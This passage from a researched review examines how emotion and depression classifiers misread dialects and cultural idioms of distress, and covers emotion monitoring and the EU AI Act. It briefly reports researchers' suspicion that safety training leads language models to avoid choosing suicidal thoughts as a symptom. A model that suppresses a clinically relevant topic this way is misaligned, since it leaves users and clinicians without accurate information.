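Srirag and colleagues also examined texts that Mistral, their best model, had misclassified. They counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts but only 9 in 70 Australian ones. This suggests that dialect confuses the model, but they didn't count the features in texts it classified correctly. If those contain just as many, dialect may not be the cause.

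Polarity classification carried over fairly well when Mistral was trained on one variety of English and tested on another, but sarcasm detection did not. Sarcasm often depends on local knowledge, and even native speakers disagreed about it, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.63. For *Nek Minit* (2025), an Australian and an Indian researcher each explained 150 sarcastic posts from their own country, so testers can check whether a model interprets the sarcasm correctly. Every post in that set is sarcastic, so it can't be used to measure how often a model labels sincere posts as sarcastic.

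BESSTIE shows that the difficulty with dialect isn't limited to African American writers. It has no emotion labels, so it can't show whether classifiers read anger into Indian English.

### Attempts at a repair

Latimer's anger gap was only slightly smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, so the extra training on community texts helped little.

Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both the African American English and the standard version of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gaps between versions shrank for traits such as laziness and incoherence but grew for aggression and rudeness, the two traits closest to anger. When it rated both versions together, the gaps for aggression and rudeness shrank, but those for several other traits grew.

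*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method that needs no retraining. The team had Gemini translate 17,479 tweets from the dialect into Standard American English and back. Six open models then labelled all three versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The original and standard versions got different labels for 15 to 53 per cent of tweets, depending on the model. The translation or unstable model answers may have caused some of these changes, so the team repeated the comparison using only tweets whose original and back-translated versions got the same label. The standard version's label still differed for 13 to 48 per cent of them.

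To reduce these differences, the team recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for the standard and dialect versions of thousands of tweets. They averaged the differences between the two sets of activations to get a direction from the standard version towards the dialect. While the model read new text, they added a small amount of this direction at the four layers that seemed to matter most for its dialect preference. This technique, called activation steering, raised the share of pairs with matching labels by 4 to 14 percentage points. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 74 to 86 per cent. No model reached a higher share, so every model still gave different labels to at least 14 per cent of pairs.

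A model can give a text and its standard English version the same label and still be wrong; for example, a model that labeled every text "neutral" would match perfectly. The standard version may also lose some of the original's feeling, in which case training a model to treat the two alike, as Kondapally and colleagues did, would teach it to overlook that feeling. Of the three repairs, only Latimer has been compared with emotion labels from people who speak the dialect.

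## Distress screening and emotion monitoring

The harm a wrong label does depends on how it is used. If a program labels a joking tweet as angry and the label is one of thousands on a chart, nobody may notice. If a helpline uses the label to decide whom to answer first, a person in danger may have to wait. Depression screening is a well-studied use like the helpline's, and many depressed people don't begin by saying they are sad.

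### What depressed patients mention

Parker, Cheah and Roy (2001), in *Do the Chinese somatize depression?*, compared 50 depressed Chinese outpatients in Malaysia with 50 depressed white outpatients in Australia. The symptom that had led them to see the psychiatrist was a bodily one for 60 per cent of the Malaysian patients and 13 per cent of the Australians. The patients then marked which of 39 symptoms they had experienced in the past week. The table gives some of their answers.

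| Symptom | Australian patients | Malaysian Chinese patients |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 98% | 70% |
| Sadness | 94% | 62% |
| Feeling helpless or hopeless | 94% | 36% |
| Insomnia | 86% | 84% |
| Body aches and pains | 64% | 64% |
| Chest pain | 33% | 62% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 54% | 84% |

Bodily symptoms were common in both the Malaysian and Australian patients, and most of the larger differences were in feelings. The Malaysians reported less sadness but more suicidal thoughts, so a group that reports less sadness is not necessarily at lower risk of suicide. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to culture. The Australians all saw the same psychiatrist, while the Malaysians came from a hospital clinic and five primary care clinics, and 42 per cent of the Malaysians were manual workers.

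A user might write to a health app, "I haven't slept for weeks, my head hurts and my chest feels tight." A word list for sadness would match few of these words. A classifier limited to Ekman's six emotions would probably label the message "neutral" if it has that option and "fear" if it doesn't. A program that refers people to a counsellor when their messages sound sad would miss this user.

Adding words for bodily symptoms to the list creates a different problem, because people without depression also sleep badly and have headaches. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who write to the app are depressed, and 60 per cent of the depressed writers and 20 per cent of the others mention such a symptom. A program that flags every mention will find 60 of the depressed writers and wrongly flag 180 others.

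### Idioms of distress

An idiom of distress is a way of experiencing and expressing suffering that a community shares and recognises. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) traces research on these idioms to a 1981 article by the anthropologist Mark Nichter. Idioms of distress differ from the bodily metaphors of ordinary speech, such as a cooling heart, because people use them to tell others that they are suffering and may need help.

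One example is *kufungisisa*, which means "thinking too much" in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. According to *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa*, Shona speakers use it for both a symptom and a cause of emotional illness. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists it among its cultural concepts of distress. Kaiser and colleagues found similar idioms in 138 publications, including 60 from Africa, 41 from Southeast Asia and only 4 from the United States or Europe. People typically described worries that kept returning, and some compared them to a film reel or a cassette tape going round.

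Only 15 of the 138 publications linked the idiom "thinking too much" to sadness. The true link may be stronger, since 77 of the 138 mentioned the idiom only briefly. The English translation, "I am thinking too much," contains no sad word for a classifier to detect, and an American annotator might take it as a remark about overanalysing a decision.

Another example is the Nepali *man dukheko*, or pain of the "heart-mind". *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) cites fieldwork in which the phrase covered spiritual, social and bodily suffering that Western diagnoses don't capture. A literal translation could be mistaken for a description of heartbreak or a heart problem.

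Kaiser and colleagues warn against adding such phrases to a list of signs of depression, as developers might be tempted to do. "Thinking too much" overlaps to varying degrees with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and people within one culture use it in different ways. They also describe how humanitarian organisations in Liberia treated a local syndrome called Open Mole as PTSD, and so dismissed the losses people were using it to talk about.

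The idioms are still useful for screening. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study in Sri Lanka in which local idioms predicted how badly people were functioning, beyond what a PTSD scale and a depression questionnaire predicted. The safest use in software is probably to have the idiom prompt a person to ask more questions, rather than to convert it into a diagnosis.

### Is the contrast between East and West real?

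The claim that Asians express depression through the body and Westerners through feelings has drawn much criticism. *Somatic presentations of distress in China* (Zaroff, Davis and colleagues, 2012) reports that bodily symptoms are no more common in people of Chinese descent than in people of European descent when researchers use standardised assessments. For *Are American psychiatric outpatients more depressed than Chinese outpatients?*, Hurwicz, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the same interview to 99 Taiwanese and 97 American outpatients. The Taiwanese scored higher on both bodily symptoms and depression.

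Western patients may be the ones who report depression in an unusual way. *The effects of the gender-culture interaction on self-reports of depressive symptoms*, which compares Egyptians and Canadians, cites evidence that much of the difference comes from Westerners' emphasis on sadness and negative thoughts. Parker's results fit this, since the Malaysian patients scored only somewhat higher on bodily items but much lower on items about thoughts and feelings.

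Patients' answers also depend on how doctors ask. Michael Bagby, who worked on a study of more than 200 Chinese and Canadian patients, told CTV News that how the questions were asked changed how much the Chinese patients talked about physical rather than psychological symptoms.

The pattern also does not split along East-West lines. *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults*, a review of research in the United States, cites a study in which people reported poor sleep and tiredness about twice as often as depressed mood. In *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, low mood was still the most widely reported symptom, appearing in 12 of 14 papers, while pain and poor sleep each appeared in 8.

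These objections weaken the idea that depression itself is a different illness in China. They do less to help a text classifier, which can't ask questions and has only what people choose to write. A classifier is more like a doctor hearing a patient's first complaint, which is what Parker and colleagues' figures of 60 and 13 per cent describe, than a researcher with a checklist. But the objections are a good reason not to hard-code the stereotype. A program built to look for bodily complaints from Chinese users would miss the quarter of Parker's Malaysian patients who came because of their mood.

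A screening tool can ask people about their symptoms directly instead of inferring distress from their writing. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026), a pilot study, proposes a chatbot that asks the questions of the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire, in conversational Pidgin. It argues that general-purpose models often misread the idioms and proverbs Nigerians use for distress, so the chatbot also has to understand the answers.

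### Depression detectors on Twitter

Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested whether depression detectors work for English-language Twitter users in seven countries. They searched for phrases such as "I'm depressed", then read the posts to decide whether each person was sincerely disclosing depression. They judged only 267 of the 1,556 users they reviewed to be sincere, so even explicit phrases like these are weak evidence of depression. They added 264 users from the same countries who had not used the phrases, and removed the disclosures from the text before testing.

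The researchers trained a simple logistic regression model based on word frequencies and MentalLongformer, a language model adapted to mental-health text. They trained each on two existing collections of tweets, CLPsych and the larger MTL. The table groups the results into the Global North (the United States, Britain and Australia) and the Global South (the Philippines, South Africa, India and Nigeria). The shares of wrongly flagged users are estimated from the published recall and F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of depressed and other users in each region.

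| Model and training data | North: depressed users found | North: others wrongly flagged | South: depressed users found | South: others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, CLPsych | 47% | about 15% | 17% | about 4% |
| MentalLongformer, CLPsych | 45% | about 10% | 17% | about 4% |
| Word frequencies, MTL | 76% | about 65% | 17% | about 14% |
| MentalLongformer, MTL | 90% | about 75% | 48% | about 23% |

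All four detectors missed far more depressed users in the South than in the North. When trained on CLPsych data, they found nearly half of the depressed users in the North and about one in six in the South, and they raised few false alarms in either.

MentalLongformer trained on MTL, in the last row, has the best F1 in both regions, at 0.68 in the North and 0.56 in the South. A buyer comparing F1 scores would choose it, but it flagged about three quarters of the northern users who had not disclosed depression. It separated users who had disclosed depression from those who had not slightly better in the South, where its F1 was lower. Part of its apparent advantage in the North comes from flagging almost everybody there, which produces a fairly high F1 when half the test users are depressed.

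Ali and colleagues conclude that all the models struggled with users from Nigeria and India. But the Nigerian group had only 15 depressed users, so finding one more would raise recall by 7 points. The best model found 5 of the 15. In the Indian group, it found about 13 of the 19 depressed users, and its F1 was higher for India (0.70) than for the United States (0.64). The other three models found between 2 and 5 of the 19.

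Some of the Southern users mixed English with Tagalog or Hausa, which the filter for English posts had missed. This mixing, rather than differences in how people express depression, may explain some of the failures. But the test included only people who had announced their depression in standard English phrases. It left out people who described it only as thinking too much, so the real gap could be larger.

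### Facebook posts by Black and white Americans

A gap can also appear within one country and one language. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had filled in the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half were white, matched by age and gender.

Earlier research found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues confirmed this for white participants, but Black participants' use of these words did not vary with depression. Black participants also used them more overall, so a detector that counts them could wrongly flag Black users who are not depressed. The use of five groups of negative words, including words for worthlessness and not belonging, also rose with depression only among white participants.

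The team then trained models to predict the PHQ-9 score and measured how closely the predictions correlated with the real scores.

| Training posts | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in depression scores, and one of 0.13 for less than 2 per cent, so neither is strong enough to screen an individual.

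Training on Black users' own posts made no difference to the predictions for Black users, so local data may not be enough to fix a classifier. Errors by outside annotators can't explain this, because the labels came from the participants' own answers. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or that it shows in features they didn't examine, such as tone of voice.

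De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks the setting is a more likely explanation. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice may save expressions of distress for private conversations. He also notes that BERT, the language model in the study, was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models have been trained on far more informal text. Testing a current model on private messages from consenting participants would help settle the question.

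De Freitas adds that many apps respond better to explicit statements, such as "I want to cut myself", than to vague ones, such as "I just want to suffer". People of any background who express distress indirectly are therefore at a disadvantage.

### Asking a model to answer as a patient

If large language models have learned how depression differs between countries, they might correct for those differences. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) told five models to consider a person with depression who was American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian. The models picked one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of them bodily. The five models, three symptom counts and two versions of the prompt gave 30 settings.

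When the prompts were in English, the models matched the clinical pattern in 3 of the 30, choosing bodily symptoms more often for the Asian personas and psychological ones more often for the Western personas. In most settings the persona's country made little difference, and the models usually chose tiredness, depressed mood or loss of interest for all personas.

The team then wrote the prompts for the Asian personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. The results moved closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 settings, which is what we would expect if the change of language shifted the answers in a random direction. The improvement was statistically significant only for a small DeepSeek model, and GPT-4o's results moved away from the pattern in every setting. Because the Western prompts stayed in English, any change could also reflect how a model handles Hindi or Japanese rather than what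 it has learned about patients in India or Japan.

If critics of the East–West contrast are right, the models weren't entirely wrong to give similar answers for every country. Tiredness and depressed mood were common in both of Parker's groups. The models failed more clearly on suicidal thoughts, which they almost never chose when prompted in English, although more than half of the patients in each of Parker's groups reported them. Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training suppresses the subject. The models were mostly small, and GPT-4o is now old, so the study doesn't show how current systems would answer.

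### Seeing distress that isn't there

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. They had 321 Americans judge whether each writer showed no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. Some raters belonged to the group concerned and knew which forum the post came from, while others did neither.

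When the community judged that a post showed no distress or mild distress, the open models agreed only 31 to 44 per cent of the time, and most of their errors were overestimates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. The outside human raters overestimated about as often as they underestimated (18 and 19 per cent), so an outside perspective alone does not explain the models' overestimates.

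Ingroup raters were slightly more likely than outsiders to agree with their community's label (odds ratio 1.18). If outsiders agreed 70 per cent of the time, for example, ingroup raters would agree about 73 per cent of the time. Part of this gap may come from knowing the forum rather than sharing the identity.

Telling the models about the community reduced the overestimates but sometimes produced underestimates instead. A helpline that used such a model might therefore flag fewer people who are coping but miss some who aren't. The problem may be somewhat smaller in ordinary posts than in this sample, because the researchers used keywords and a language model to find posts with signs of distress.

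### Who monitors emotion in text

Organisations already act on such labels. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its users followed and sent an alert when it found phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". The charity withdrew it within days, after critics objected that the people it scanned had not consented. Its list of English phrases would also have missed most of the idioms described above.

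Crisis Text Line, an American service that people contact by text message, uses an algorithm to move the people at highest risk to the front of the queue. The algorithm learned from the outcomes of past conversations, so annotators did not have to label emotions. The organisation has reported that the word "ibuprofen" predicted a need for emergency services far better than the word "suicide". A word that signals danger among American texters may not do so elsewhere, so a service in another country would need to train its algorithm on its own records.

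The software company Zendesk sells a feature that labels customers' support messages on a scale from very negative to very positive, which companies can use to decide which to answer first. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, whose software analyses workers' messages on platforms such as Slack, including their sentiment. Aware said its sentiment tool reported on groups and did not name individuals.

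Reporting results by group protects individuals from some errors, but comparing offices carries the same risk as comparing countries. A measured difference in morale between offices in Lagos and London may come from how a classifier handles Nigerian English.

Researchers also monitor the mood of the public. The Hedonometer, run from the University of Vermont, has used happiness scores for individual words to chart Twitter's average mood each day. Mapping mood by neighbourhood is riskier than charting a daily average, because classifiers falsely detect anger in African American English, which can make Black areas look hostile.

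### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in citing cultural variation as a reason to distrust emotion recognition. Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble, raises serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites limited reliability and the difficulty of applying results beyond the original setting.

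The Act's definition is narrower than this concern. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which covers physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face or voice. The words of a message are not biometric data, so the definition excludes programs that classify text alone, but it includes programs that infer emotion from typing rhythm.

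Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and has applied since February 2025. The article doesn't mention biometric data, so it might cover text if read literally. The European Commission's guidelines, also published that month, limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from running a text classifier on transcripts of the same calls.

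Two other rules use the same definition. One, in Article 50, requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system. It took effect in August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). The other rule classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, 2026, *EU AI Act Update*). The same amendments added bans that start on 2 December 2026, but according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, these concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

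Text classifiers can still be high-risk under the Act if they are used for certain purposes, such as evaluating job applicants, monitoring workers' performance and behaviour, or sorting emergency calls. From December 2027, these rules would probably cover an employer that used a text emotion classifier to assess individual staff, even though the classifier would not count as emotion recognition under the Act. They probably would not cover a shop that sorts customers' complaints by anger.
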